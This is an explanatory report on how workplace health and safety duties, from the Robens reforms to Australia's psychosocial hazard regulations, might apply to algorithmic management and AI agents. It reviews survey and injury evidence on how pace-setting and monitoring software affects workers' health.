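# Workplace Health and Safety Duties as a Way to Regulate Deployed AI

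## How workplace safety law works

Workplace health and safety law makes whoever runs a business responsible for finding and controlling the risks that its work creates, and gives inspectors the power to enforce this. In Britain, the European Union and Australia, the core of this law is a general statutory duty to protect people from those risks, which lawyers also call a duty of care. The duty sets a result to achieve instead of a list of rules to follow. Legislators wrote it with machinery, chemicals and building sites in mind, but since 2024 they have begun to apply it to algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales and the EU. Part of the appeal is that the duty already covers almost every workplace and inspectors already enforce it. How well it suits software is harder to judge, and depends on how the duty works in ordinary cases.

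### From factory rules to a general duty

For more than a century and a half, British governments regulated dangerous work one hazard at a time. When an accident or scandal exposed a hazard, Parliament or a minister would write a rule for it. By the 1960s this method was struggling. According to the historian Mike Esbester, workplace deaths and injuries rose from 450,000 in 1961 to 513,000 in 1969. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the whole system.

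Lord Robens and colleagues (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, concluded that Britain had too much safety law and that much of it was bad. They counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Regulations still governed cutting files by hand and a lead-making process that nobody used any more, while some five million people in places such as schools, hospitals and airports had no statutory protection at all. Which rules applied could depend on what kind of premises an inspector was standing in. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, a factory inspector could not tell whether the demolition of some old oil tanks fell under the factory rules or the construction rules, and the point was still open two weeks later when the site exploded. (The committee did not suggest that the confusion caused the explosion.)

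The committee's best evidence came from 140 building sites that factory inspectors watched for six months in 1966. The inspectors recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of a regulation. Most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. This is good evidence that detailed rules missed most of the problem, though it does not show that a different kind of law would have caught it. The committee also conceded that the old approach had coincided with a large fall in the factory death rate, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s.

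They proposed putting a short statement of overriding duties at the top of the law, with fewer regulations beneath it and codes of practice that officials could revise as technology changed. Their larger aim was "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which firms and their workers would look for risks themselves instead of waiting for an inspector to enforce the rules. Parliament adopted most of this in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work, so far as is "reasonably practicable". *The law*, a guide by Britain's national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that this phrase means balancing the level of risk against the money, time or trouble needed to control it.

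History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* records that some critics thought the Robens committee's new philosophy was naive. The criticism has some merit. The committee believed that apathy was the most important single cause of accidents, but this explanation fits a careless employer better than one who profits from a risk, for instance by running a production line faster than people can safely work.

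The European Community took a similar course with *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually known as the Framework Directive. A directive binds member states to a result, and each state then writes it into national law. This one applies to all sectors, public and private, apart from certain activities such as those of the armed forces and the police, according to EU-OSHA's *Directive 89/391/EEC*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. Its structure runs from the general to the particular:

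- Article 5 places the general duty on the employer, and it extends to every aspect of safety and health related to the work.
- Article 6 sets out principles of prevention. Employers should avoid risks, evaluate those they cannot avoid, and tackle risks at their source.
- Later articles require risk assessments, information, training and consultation.
- Separate "individual directives" add detail on particular subjects, such as work equipment, display screens and the lifting of loads.

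Article 6 also requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technologies, a provision that predates today's workplace AI by decades. The European Commission reviewed the directive in 2004, along with five of the individual directives. According to EU-OSHA, the Commission found a stronger culture of prevention across the Union but also flaws in how the law was applied.

Australia's version is the most relevant to AI, because New South Wales built its new duty on it. The country's governments agreed in 2008 to replace their separate safety statutes with a common template, the model work health and safety (WHS) laws. The template has no legal force until a jurisdiction enacts it. The laws took effect in the Commonwealth, New South Wales, Queensland and the two territories on 1 January 2012, in South Australia and Tasmania a year later, and in Western Australia in March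 2022, according to *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2025), a discussion paper from Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the template. Victoria still has its own statute.

The model laws have three tiers. An Act sets out the duties, regulations cover particular hazards, and codes of practice give practical guidance. *Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (Boland, 2018), the first national review, found overwhelming support for this structure, though small businesses repeatedly told Boland that they wanted someone to tell them what to do. A South Australian coroner also favoured more express mandatory rules after an inquest into the death of a worker named Jorge Castillo-Riffo. A general duty covers hazards that no legislator foresaw, but it leaves businesses less certain about how to comply than specific rules do.

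### Who owes the duty, and to whom

The employer is the main duty holder under the British Act. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects everyone else whom the business may affect, including contractors, customers and passers-by. A case in the Robens report shows why the wider protection was needed. A factory inspector pointed out a defective spin-dryer in a laundry. The owner moved it to a self-service launderette, which fell outside the safety statutes because it had no employees. The spin-dryer seriously injured two children there.

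Australia replaced the employer as the main duty holder with the "person conducting a business or undertaking", or PCBU. Companies, sole traders and public bodies can all be PCBUs, whether or not they employ anyone. Australia's Department of Jobs and Small Business explained the change by pointing to contractors, labour hire, franchises, outworkers and volunteers, who all work outside the traditional employment relationship. A PCBU owes its duty to workers it engages and to those whose activities it influences or directs, and it must not put other people at risk. The Framework Directive is narrower because it defines a worker as someone employed by an employer. This difference matters a good deal for people who get their work through an app.

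Other people owe duties alongside the PCBU. Company officers, such as directors, must take active steps to make sure that the business complies. Those who design, make, import or supply things for use at work also have duties, known as upstream duties. When several parties have duties over the same risk, none can transfer its duty to another. Each must meet its duty as far as its influence and control over the risk allow, and they must consult and coordinate with each other. Boland found that many businesses did not know how to do this in practice, and listed it as an area where the laws were not operating as intended. Firms that buy their management software from another company face the same difficulty.

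The general duty and negligence both involve taking reasonable care, but the general duty applies before anyone gets hurt, and breaking it is a criminal offence that a regulator can prosecute. In a negligence claim, an injured person sues for compensation and has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. If a factory runs a press with no guard for a year and nobody is injured, nobody can bring a negligence claim, but the factory has been committing an offence the whole time.

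Australia's model work health and safety law has three categories of offence, none of which requires an injury. According to Safe Work Australia's *Summary of the Key Components of the Model Work Health and Safety Bill*, Category 1 is reckless conduct, without reasonable excuse, that exposes a person to a risk of death or serious injury or illness. Category 2 is a failure to comply with a duty that exposes a person to the same risk, but without recklessness. Category 3 covers other failures to comply. All three carry fines, and Category 1 can also bring a prison sentence. Boland recommended a further offence of industrial manslaughter for cases in which someone dies.

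### Managing a risk: the unguarded machine

To meet the duty, a business identifies hazards, assesses the risks, controls them, and reviews the controls, in a repeating cycle. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as an exposed point on a parcel warehouse conveyor where the belt runs onto a powered roller. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity.

Identifying the hazard means looking at how people use the conveyor, including when they clean it or clear a jam, and asking them about it. It also means counting near misses, because a sleeve that catches in the roller and tears free is as informative as a broken wrist. The Robens committee drew on H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, who had argued since the 1930s that a firm that studies only its injuries finds out about only a fraction of its problem, and too late.

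Assessing the risk means asking how badly the roller could hurt someone and how often anyone comes near it. A crushed hand is a severe injury, and it is fairly likely if staff clear jams twenty times a shift.

The business then chooses controls in a set order of preference, the hierarchy of controls:

| Level | What it does | For the conveyor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Replace the powered section with a gravity chute |
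| Substitution | Swaps in something less dangerous | Fit a weaker drive that stalls when something catches |
| Isolation and engineering | Puts a barrier between people and the hazard | Bolt on a guard, or fit a gate that cuts the power when it opens |
| Administrative controls | Changes what people do | Train staff to lock off the power before they clear a jam |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the individual | Issue gloves |

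The insurer Aviva's *Health and Safety at Work* illustrates the top level with the rule that employers must prevent falls by avoiding work at height where they can. A chute ranks above a lock-off procedure because it protects even a new recruit at the end of a night shift, whereas the procedure protects only those who remember it every time. Gloves generally come last, and here they may increase the danger, because a roller can catch the glove and drag the hand in. Most workplaces use a mixture of measures, but a business that goes straight to training and gloves has to explain why it could not reasonably do better.

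Review is the step firms most easily neglect. Suppose the warehouse speeds up the belt by a fifth. Parcels now jam more often, so a worker with a target to meet has a reason to take the guard off. The original assessment is then out of date, even though the roller and the guard are the same as before.

### Consulting workers

Workers usually know about a hazard, such as a missing machine guard, before management does. British coalminers have had a right to appoint their own inspectors since 1872, and the Robens committee found that these inspectors made over 5,500 inspections of coalmines in 1970. The committee wanted every employer to have a duty to consult workers, but it preferred not to prescribe how and admitted that the duty would be hard to enforce strictly. The 1974 Act went somewhat further by allowing ministers to make regulations under which recognised trade unions appoint safety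 representatives, whom employers must consult.

In Australia, workers elect a health and safety representative from among themselves. A trained representative can direct colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. The representative can also issue a provisional improvement notice, which requires the business to fix a breach unless an inspector overturns the notice. Boland judged that the system works well where businesses embrace it, but found that genuine consultation does not always happen. This weakens a model of regulation that relies on workers to notice what inspectors cannot.

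### From advice to prosecution

A business can ignore all of this, and the Robens committee found that the old sanctions did little to stop that. In 1970 British factory inspectors made around 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine under the Factories Act was £40. The committee described a London asbestos firm that inspectors visited many times between 1953 and 1968. The inspectors knew conditions were bad and prosecuted once, in 1964, but apparently never sought a court order to make the firm fix them.

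The committee therefore proposed two notices that an inspector could issue without first going to court. These notices are now the middle level of enforcement in both Britain and Australia. Most contact between inspectors and firms stays at the lowest level, which is advice and persuasion.

The next step up is an improvement notice. Under section 21 of the British Act, an inspector can serve one on someone they believe is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again. The notice names the provision, gives reasons and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. The warehouse, for example, might have three weeks to fit a guard to the conveyor.

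A prohibition notice stops an activity, immediately if necessary. An inspector can issue one if they believe there is a risk of serious personal injury, without identifying a breach of any particular rule. For example, if staff are reaching past a moving roller, the inspector can shut down the production line the same day. A business can appeal to a tribunal against either kind of notice. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force while the tribunal decides.

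Prosecution is the most severe enforcement measure. The Robens committee wanted to reserve it for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, because it thought that most breaches came from oversight or inefficiency, which criminal trials do little to correct. The facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution, as HSE's guide for inspectors, *Improvement and prohibition notices*, points out. A conviction in Britain can now bring an unlimited fine for a company and up to two years in prison for an individual.

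Which body enforces the Act depends on the workplace. Section 18 of the Act divides enforcement in Britain between HSE, local authorities and specialist bodies for railways and nuclear sites, so some of the fragmentation that troubled the Robens committee survives.

### Algorithmic management and AI agents

Two kinds of software now test this legal framework. One is algorithmic management software, which allocates, paces, monitors, evaluates or disciplines work. In the parcel warehouse, for example, each worker might carry a handheld scanner that shows the next item to fetch and the number of seconds allowed. The system logs every pause, and at the end of the shift a supervisor receives a list of the slowest workers and issues warnings. Such a system can exhaust workers and give them a reason to reach past a machine's guard, even though it cannot crush a hand itself.

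An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or the physical world. The same warehouse might use an agent to keep its conveyors running. The agent reads fault reports, orders parts, books a technician and restarts the line once the repair is recorded as complete. If that record is wrong, the agent could restart the line while the technician's hand is still in the machine.

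On a plain reading, the general duty covers software that sets the pace of a shift or restarts a conveyor. Section 2 of the British Act extends to "plant and systems of work", and such software appears to be part of a system of work. But an inspector cannot see a target inside a program as easily as a missing guard on a machine. A supplier in another country may also change the software overnight, whereas a guard stays as the fitter left it. It is therefore unclear whether a body of law designed for machines that stay the same, and for managers who know how their own equipment works, can govern these systems.

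## Evidence that algorithmic management affects workers' health

Algorithmic management probably harms some workers' health. The average effect looks small, and the clearest problems are among people doing physical work that software closely tracks and directs. The evidence is strongest for lost autonomy, fairly good for stress and pain, and mixed for accidents. Most claims about generative AI and AI agents are still conjecture. Nearly all the health studies surveyed people only once, so they show that workers under algorithmic management report worse health but cannot prove that the software caused it.

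### How common it is

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely because researchers count different things. The most detailed come from AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that software automatically allocates working time for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. It gives instructions to 10% and sets the rate of work for 5%.

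In EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), a survey of more than 28,000 workers, 48% said that digital technology determines how fast they work. The gap between 5% and 48% probably comes from differences in the questions, since a full inbox can determine someone's pace without any program managing them. Monitoring figures vary in the same way. The JRC found that employers digitally record the working hours of 37% of workers, while Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that a computer program monitors the performance of about 17%.

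Surveys of employers give the highest estimates of how common algorithmic management is. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers for the OECD and found at least one algorithmic management tool in 90% of American firms, 79% of firms in the European countries studied and 40% of Japanese firms. A firm counts if it uses a single tool anywhere, so these figures are a poor guide to how many workers are affected. A more useful finding is that 27% of the managers worried that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health, since managers have little reason to exaggerate that problem.

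The number of workers under close control matters more for health than the number who have any contact with the software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues classify about 7% of EU workers as subject to "physical platformisation", in which devices track a worker's location or movements and software directs the work. This is common in transport and logistics. A further 2%, or three to four million people, are under every type of monitoring and algorithmic management the survey identified. For another 9%, mostly in offices, software tracks their computer activity and evaluates their performance.

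### Why it might make people ill

Researchers often explain this kind of harm with the job demand-control model, which the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. Demands are how much a person has to do and how fast, and control is how far they can decide how to do it and use their skills. Heavy demands put the body on alert. People with control can reduce this tension by changing the order of tasks, easing off for ten minutes or asking for help, while people without it stay tense. The model therefore predicts the most strain in jobs that combine high demands with low control, and less in equally demanding jobs that let people organise their own work. Later versions add support from colleagues as a third factor.

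The handheld scanner in the parcel warehouse could increase the demands on workers by limiting the seconds allowed for each item. It could also reduce their control, because the software now decides what they fetch next, which they used to decide themselves. Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, drew on a review of 39 studies and found that higher demands and fewer resources for coping with them often occurred together, both on platforms and in traditional workplaces.

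Pace is the most direct of the proposed routes to harm. Fast, repetitive work gives muscles less time to recover, and tight targets give people a reason to skip precautions. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) compared practices using the AIM-WORK data and found that software regulating how people carry out tasks, and how fast, had the strongest links to intense work and low discretion. Exposure to several practices at once tended to make conditions worse.

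Loss of control has the best support of any route by which algorithmic management could affect workers' health. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compared workers under every type of monitoring and algorithmic management with workers who used digital tools but faced neither. Autonomy was 0.30 standard deviations lower in the first group after adjusting for country, sector, occupation, income and other factors. This is a moderate difference, and the adjustments barely reduced it.

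Monitoring might harm workers even when the pace of work is comfortable, because people who know that a system logs every pause may never feel able to relax. The Australian Workers' Union has described a distribution centre where some staff reportedly had panic attacks before work, according to Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). A union's account of one site cannot show how common this is, but the survey evidence also suggests that monitoring is harmful.

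Algorithmic management could plausibly also harm workers' health by making their hours unpredictable, but the evidence for this is thinner. Scheduling software can match staffing to demand in small blocks of time, so a shop can bring someone in for the lunchtime rush and send them home afterwards. Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation* describes continuous working days breaking up into short paid periods with unpaid gaps between them. In AIM-WORK, people whose work is directed by software were slightly more likely to work at night (a correlation of 0.07), but this could be because industries with night shifts buy more scheduling software.

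The evidence conflicts on whether algorithmic management isolates workers. In EU-OSHA's survey, 30% of workers said that digital technology results in them working alone. Yet Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant link between close algorithmic control and how much people communicate with colleagues or managers. They suggest that digital tools open new channels while reducing direct contact, and that the two effects may cancel out. Even so, a warehouse worker who can message a supervisor may still have nobody nearby to help lift a heavy box.

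Finally, automation may remove the easy parts of a job and leave the hard ones. If a chatbot handles every change of address at a call centre, the staff spend their whole shift on angry customers and complicated complaints, without the simple calls that gave them a rest. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the limited data available partly suggest the opposite. In EU-OSHA's survey, 19% of workers said that technology gave them fewer chances to use their knowledge and skills, and 9% said that it made their tasks seem trivial or useless.

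### What the health surveys found

The largest study of health itself is *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026). It uses telephone interviews from spring 2022 with 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. Interviewers asked whether the worker's organisation used digital devices for three functions: to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, and to have other people rate their performance. They also asked whether work had caused or worsened any of five health problems in the past year.

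Each additional function raised the odds of reporting a problem by 6% to 11%. If those increases compound, a worker subject to all three functions has odds roughly 19% to 37% higher than a worker subject to none. Only monitoring was linked to all five problems.

These effects are small compared with those of more familiar stressors, such as time pressure and bullying. Each of those stressors raised the odds of stress, depression or anxiety by 85%, while each algorithmic function raised them by 6%. On these figures, a firm worried about its staff's mental health should look at workloads and bullying before its software.

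However, the small figures may understate the software's effect, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for the stressors. If a scheduling system creates time pressure that causes headaches, the adjusted figures exclude those headaches from the software's effect and include only the harm it does in other ways. Workers under more algorithmic functions did report more stressors, though the correlation was modest, at 0.19.

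In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences among 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden. They scored each person's exposure on an 11-item scale and compared high, moderate and low scorers. Severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among high scorers as among low scorers, who had little or no exposure.

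| Problem | Each added function, Europe (Müller and colleagues, odds ratio) | High against low exposure, Swedish logistics (Nilsson and colleagues, prevalence ratio) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress or distress | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| Headaches | 1.11 (includes eyestrain) | 1.68 |
| Accidents or injuries | 1.07 | 1.92 |
| Fatigue | 1.06 | Not measured |
| Poor sleep | Not measured | 1.30 (not statistically significant) |

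Some of the gap between the two columns arises because they measure different things. Nilsson and colleagues compared the two ends of a scale, whereas Müller and colleagues measured the difference for each step. Nilsson and colleagues also deliberately did not adjust for factors through which the software might cause illness, so their estimates include harm that comes through time pressure.

The Swedish estimates are probably too high. The researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and two unions publicised the survey in their newsletters. Workers with a grievance about monitoring had more reason to take part. The high-exposure group had only 84 people. The results for warehouse workers alone were weaker, with clear links only to distress and accidents.

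The accident results are the hardest to interpret. They should be the most convincing, because poor health might lead people to describe their work more negatively but is less likely to make them report an accident that never happened. Nilsson and colleagues counted only accidents that led to at least one day of sick leave. But when Müller and colleagues let the link between algorithmic management and accidents vary by country, it was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden. The Swedish accident finding is therefore supported by a larger and more representative sample, but may not hold for the rest of Europe.

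The JRC's results on stress fit the demand-control model fairly well. After the same adjustments as before, workers under every type of control had stress levels 0.18 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, and those under physical platformisation had levels 0.08 higher. Office workers tracked and evaluated by software showed no significant difference, as one would expect if monitoring does less damage to people who can still organise their own work. However, platformisation and all the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 4% of the variation in stress between workers.

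Two other analyses also link algorithmic management to worse health, though neither adds much evidence. Bowdler and colleagues cite an EU-OSHA analysis in which each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 16.5% more health issues, but it used the same survey as Müller and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings. Bowdler and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 5,141 Nordic workers, in which stress levels were nearly twice as high where employers used algorithmic management intensively.

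### Injuries in warehouses and on the road

Injury counts avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys. Labor Department figures in Occupational Health & Safety (2026) show 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in American warehouses, 5.9 in e-commerce fulfilment centres and 2.7 across private industry. Warehouse work involves heavy lifting and forklifts whether or not software sets the pace, so the comparison with other industries is weak evidence that algorithms cause injuries. The small gap between e-commerce centres and other warehouses is also weak evidence, because other warehouses use scanners and targets too.

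Comparing warehouses of the same company is more useful. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that these injuries were 40% lower in warehouses with robots. However, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that non-severe injuries were 77% higher.

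The pace of work is a likely explanation for the rise. When robots bring shelves to workers, they no longer walk between aisles or climb for stock, which removes some chances to fall. Instead, they stand in one place and repeat the same few movements as fast as the shelves arrive. But the study compares warehouses with and without robots, and robots also change the layout, the volume of goods and the type of task, so the study is only indirect evidence about pace-setting software.

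Older, cruder figures look worse for robots. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union analysis in which Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. That analysis compared raw rates, and the robotic sites may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were. It may also have defined serious injuries differently.

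How a company classifies injuries can strongly affect its reported injury rates. Amazon reports that over six years its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43%, and its rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 70%. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of Amazon's own filings by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the company's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouse employers. These findings could both be true, because a firm that moves injured workers to lighter jobs instead of sending them home lowers its lost-time rate even if just as many people get hurt. The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon had 5.1 such "light duty" cases per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 for the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

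The reliability of the records is also in dispute. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) reports a US Senate investigation's allegation that Amazon manipulates its injury data. In a letter to Amazon's chief executive, the Senate HELP Committee blamed injuries on the required pace of work, but also on warehouse design, workstations and medical care. If the committee is right about all of these, Amazon's high injury rate cannot be used to measure the effect of its software.

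The case that algorithmic management harms delivery riders rests on a plausible mechanism. A 25-minute delivery deadline gives a rider a reason to run a red light, and riders paid per delivery lose income when they rest. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a 2026 text-mining study of food delivery riders, reviews earlier research that makes this argument and concludes that tight delivery windows lead riders to take risks in traffic. Text mining can identify riders' worries, but measuring crash rates requires other data. A better test would compare crashes per kilometre before and after a platform loosened its deadlines, with riders in a similar city as a control. Without such results, the link to risky riding is credible, but the number of extra crashes is unknown.

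### Generative AI and agents

So far, workers mostly report that generative AI helps them. In AIM-WORK, 30% of EU workers had used an AI tool for work in the previous year, most often for text tasks such as writing and translation. Most of these users said it made their work easier. Workers in manufacturing and finance who use AI are also generally positive about its effect on their physical and mental health, according to the OECD's *AI and work*.

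These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who use the tools and still have their jobs. The tools can also make a job harder even when they make individual tasks easier. If a chatbot halves the time it takes to write a report, a manager may ask for twice as many, and the worker loses the spare time between them. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the same people's workloads and health over time.

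Checking AI outputs may also cause fatigue. Someone who reviews an agent's work must stay alert for rare mistakes in text or code that usually looks correct, and may be blamed for any they miss. If the agent also sets how quickly the work arrives, the job combines high demands with low control, which is harmful according to Karasek's model. Loss of skill could make this worse, because people who no longer do a task themselves may become less able to spot errors in it. Both ideas are plausible, but as claims about health they remain conjecture. The AIM-WORK results cover chatbots that workers chose to use, so they provide little evidence about agents that assign work to people.

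*The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026) provides some early evidence about fear of replacement. Employees who felt more heavily managed by algorithms had worse health, and the study traced part of the link to frustrated autonomy and part to anxiety that AI would replace them. Anxious employees may also be more likely to feel managed by algorithms, so the cause could run in either direction.

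### Safety benefits

The fall in severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses is the best evidence that automation can also protect people. It fits a wider pattern described by the JRC's researchers in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Case studies often found that digital systems reduced physical risks but made psychosocial ones worse. A firm that counts only physical injuries would miss the psychosocial harm and conclude that its new system had made work safer.

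Fatigue alerts are harder to judge. The OECD surveyed 15 uses of algorithmic management, including the monitoring of fatigue and of health and safety. This shows that such products exist, but not that they prevent accidents. Fatigue alerts also require constant monitoring, the function that Müller and colleagues linked most consistently to poor health. Their effect on health and safety probably depends largely on what happens after the alert. A lorry driver has reason to welcome a system that leads to a paid rest break, but may have reason to fool it if it reports tiredness to a manager as poor performance.

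Software could also share out night shifts and weekends more fairly than a supervisor with favourites. Bowdler and colleagues found that evidence of benefits like this was limited and largely theoretical, and that more flexible hours often came with new forms of control. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that gig workers' freedom to choose when to work does not necessarily bring real autonomy, because prices, ratings and incentives still shape what they do.

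### The software or the target

The survey evidence has several weaknesses. The same person usually reports both the software and the symptoms, so someone fed up with their employer may report more of each. People in poor health may also end up in the jobs that use the most algorithmic management. Other errors would hide harm. Workers who become ill may leave before anyone surveys them, and some do not know that an algorithm assigns their shifts. Müller and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect because their sample included too many graduates. The net effect of these errors is unclear, and Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow workers over time.

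Even a perfect survey would not show whether the harm comes from the software or from the management target behind it. If a warehouse required each worker to fetch 300 items an hour, that pace would strain workers' shoulders whether software or a supervisor with a stopwatch enforced it.

There is some evidence that management matters more. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another paper based on AIM-WORK, found that the links to lower autonomy and more intense work were almost entirely confined to central and eastern EU countries, while results in western countries were generally neutral. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions that prevent the damage. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues similarly suggest that works councils, which represent employees inside firms, may be why Germany has relatively little physical platformisation despite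 its large manufacturing sector. But countries differ in many other ways that might explain these results, including their mix of industries and how freely people complain to interviewers.

Müller and colleagues, however, concluded that the health effects were broadly consistent across countries. Their evidence is weak because the statistical model that allowed the effects to differ between countries did not produce stable estimates for four of the five health problems. They also measured illness, while the JRC paper measured job quality, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

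The software probably contributes to the harm, however. It can time every item that every worker picks on every shift, which no supervisor could do, and this makes it practical to enforce targets that people would previously have missed, ignored or negotiated. It seems most likely that harsh targets do much of the harm and that software makes them harder to escape. An inspector may not need to separate the two effects, since the general duty covers systems of work as a whole, but a business choosing a control does, because removing the scanners will achieve little if supervisors still enforce 300 items an hour themselves.

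## Psychosocial hazards as a legal duty

Australian safety law can treat a quota of 300 items an hour as a psychosocial hazard, whether software or a supervisor enforces it. A psychosocial hazard is a feature of the design, management or social setting of work that may cause psychological harm. Because the term covers how a business manages people, safety regulators can act on software even if it has no physical contact with workers.

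The Commonwealth of Australia's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Managing Psychosocial Risk and Other Measures) Regulations* (2023) gives the federal definition of a psychosocial hazard. The hazard must arise from, or relate to, the design or management of work, the work environment, the plant (machinery and equipment) at a workplace, or the way people there behave towards each other. It must also be something that may cause psychological harm, whether or not it may cause physical harm too. Software that hands out tasks and times them fits most naturally under the design or management of work, so an inspector does not have to decide whether an algorithm counts as plant.

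### How management became a hazard

Australia's model Act defines health as both physical and psychological, so Safe Work Australia (2022) says the model laws have always applied to psychosocial risks. But for years the regulations under the Act had detailed rules on hazards such as noise and falls, and little on workloads or job design. Boland's 2018 review found that the regulations did not deal adequately with psychological risks, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin Part 1 Managing psychosocial hazards in the workplace*.

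Safe Work Australia responded in 2022 with model regulations on psychosocial risk and a model code of practice. The federal version of the regulations took effect on 1 April 2023. *Updates to psychosocial regulations in Australia*, a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that every state and territory except Victoria had adopted a version by the time it was written. Where a jurisdiction has approved the code, a court can treat it as evidence of what a business should have known.

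According to Safe Work Australia, the regulations therefore created no new area of responsibility. They made an existing duty easier to enforce, because an inspector can now point to a definition and a list of steps instead of arguing from the word "health".

### Stress, bullying and injury

Stress is a person's reaction, and a psychosocial hazard is a feature of the work that can cause it. An accountant may feel stressed in the last week of the tax year, but a short period of heavy work followed by rest is usually a low risk. The same workload every week for a year is a much higher risk. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions*, a factor meets the definition in Victoria's regulations only if it may cause a negative psychological response that creates a risk to health or safety, so a new scanner that causes only mild irritation would not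 qualify.

Some psychosocial hazards, such as bullying, involve one person mistreating another, but a quota can be a hazard even when nobody behaves badly. The supervisor who passes on the software's warnings may be polite, so a complaints procedure designed to identify a culprit will fail, whereas a risk assessment would cover the quota itself.

A hazard may lead to a diagnosed injury, but an inspector can act before anyone is ill, just as with the unguarded press. A diagnosis does not prove a breach, since the illness may have other causes or the employer may already have done everything reasonable. Workers' compensation is a separate system, and the new regulations do not change who can claim it, according to WorkSafe Victoria's guidance.

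### What a business has to weigh

A business must eliminate psychosocial risks if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise minimise them as far as it reasonably can. In choosing controls it must consider all relevant matters, of which the federal regulations list nine. Five of them bear most directly on software:

- how long, how often and how severely the hazard affects people
- how hazards may interact or combine
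- the design of the work, including its demands and tasks
- the systems of work, including how the business manages, organises and supports it
- the information, training, instruction and supervision that workers receive

The others concern the workplace's layout, workers' accommodation, plant and people's behaviour.

The second item constrains algorithmic management the most. In the parcel warehouse, the tight time limits, the fixed order of tasks and the lack of colleagues nearby might each be bearable alone, so a firm that assessed them separately could find all three acceptable. Karasek's demand-control model predicts that they do more harm together, and the regulations require the firm to consider this.

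A firm can consider all nine matters and still keep its quota if it can show that it could not reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

Victoria's separate regulations took effect on 1 December 2025, more than four years after its government promised them. They place the duty on employers rather than PCBUs, although employers must also consult independent contractors about matters the employer controls. The accompanying compliance code lists "excessive monitoring of work tasks" as an example of low job control. Employers must review their controls when someone reports a psychosocial hazard, when a health and safety representative asks, and before changing a system of work in a way that is likely to alter the risks.

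WorkSafe Victoria was not considering major changes to its enforcement approach, and told firms that its inspectors would consider how much time businesses might need to adjust. The government will review the regulations after five years. It judged that less than a year of data would be too little for an informed review.

### Safe Work Australia's guidance on AI

On 23 July 2026 Safe Work Australia released guidance on AI and digital technologies, according to the law firm Thomsons. It mainly advises businesses to manage the risks of these technologies like any others. It also advises them to consult workers before introducing a system that may affect health or safety. The table combines the guidance with a companion fact sheet, Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026).

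| Hazard | How software can create it |
| --- | --- |
| High job demands | Sets a pace that leaves too little time, or automates routine tasks and leaves only the hard ones |
| Low job demands | Takes over the stimulating tasks, or leaves people mostly reviewing AI output |
| Low job control | Fixes the pace, the method or the schedule, and checks when people take breaks |
| Poor support | Replaces access to a supervisor, or arrives without enough training |
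| Unclear roles | Changes so often that workers are unsure how to use it |
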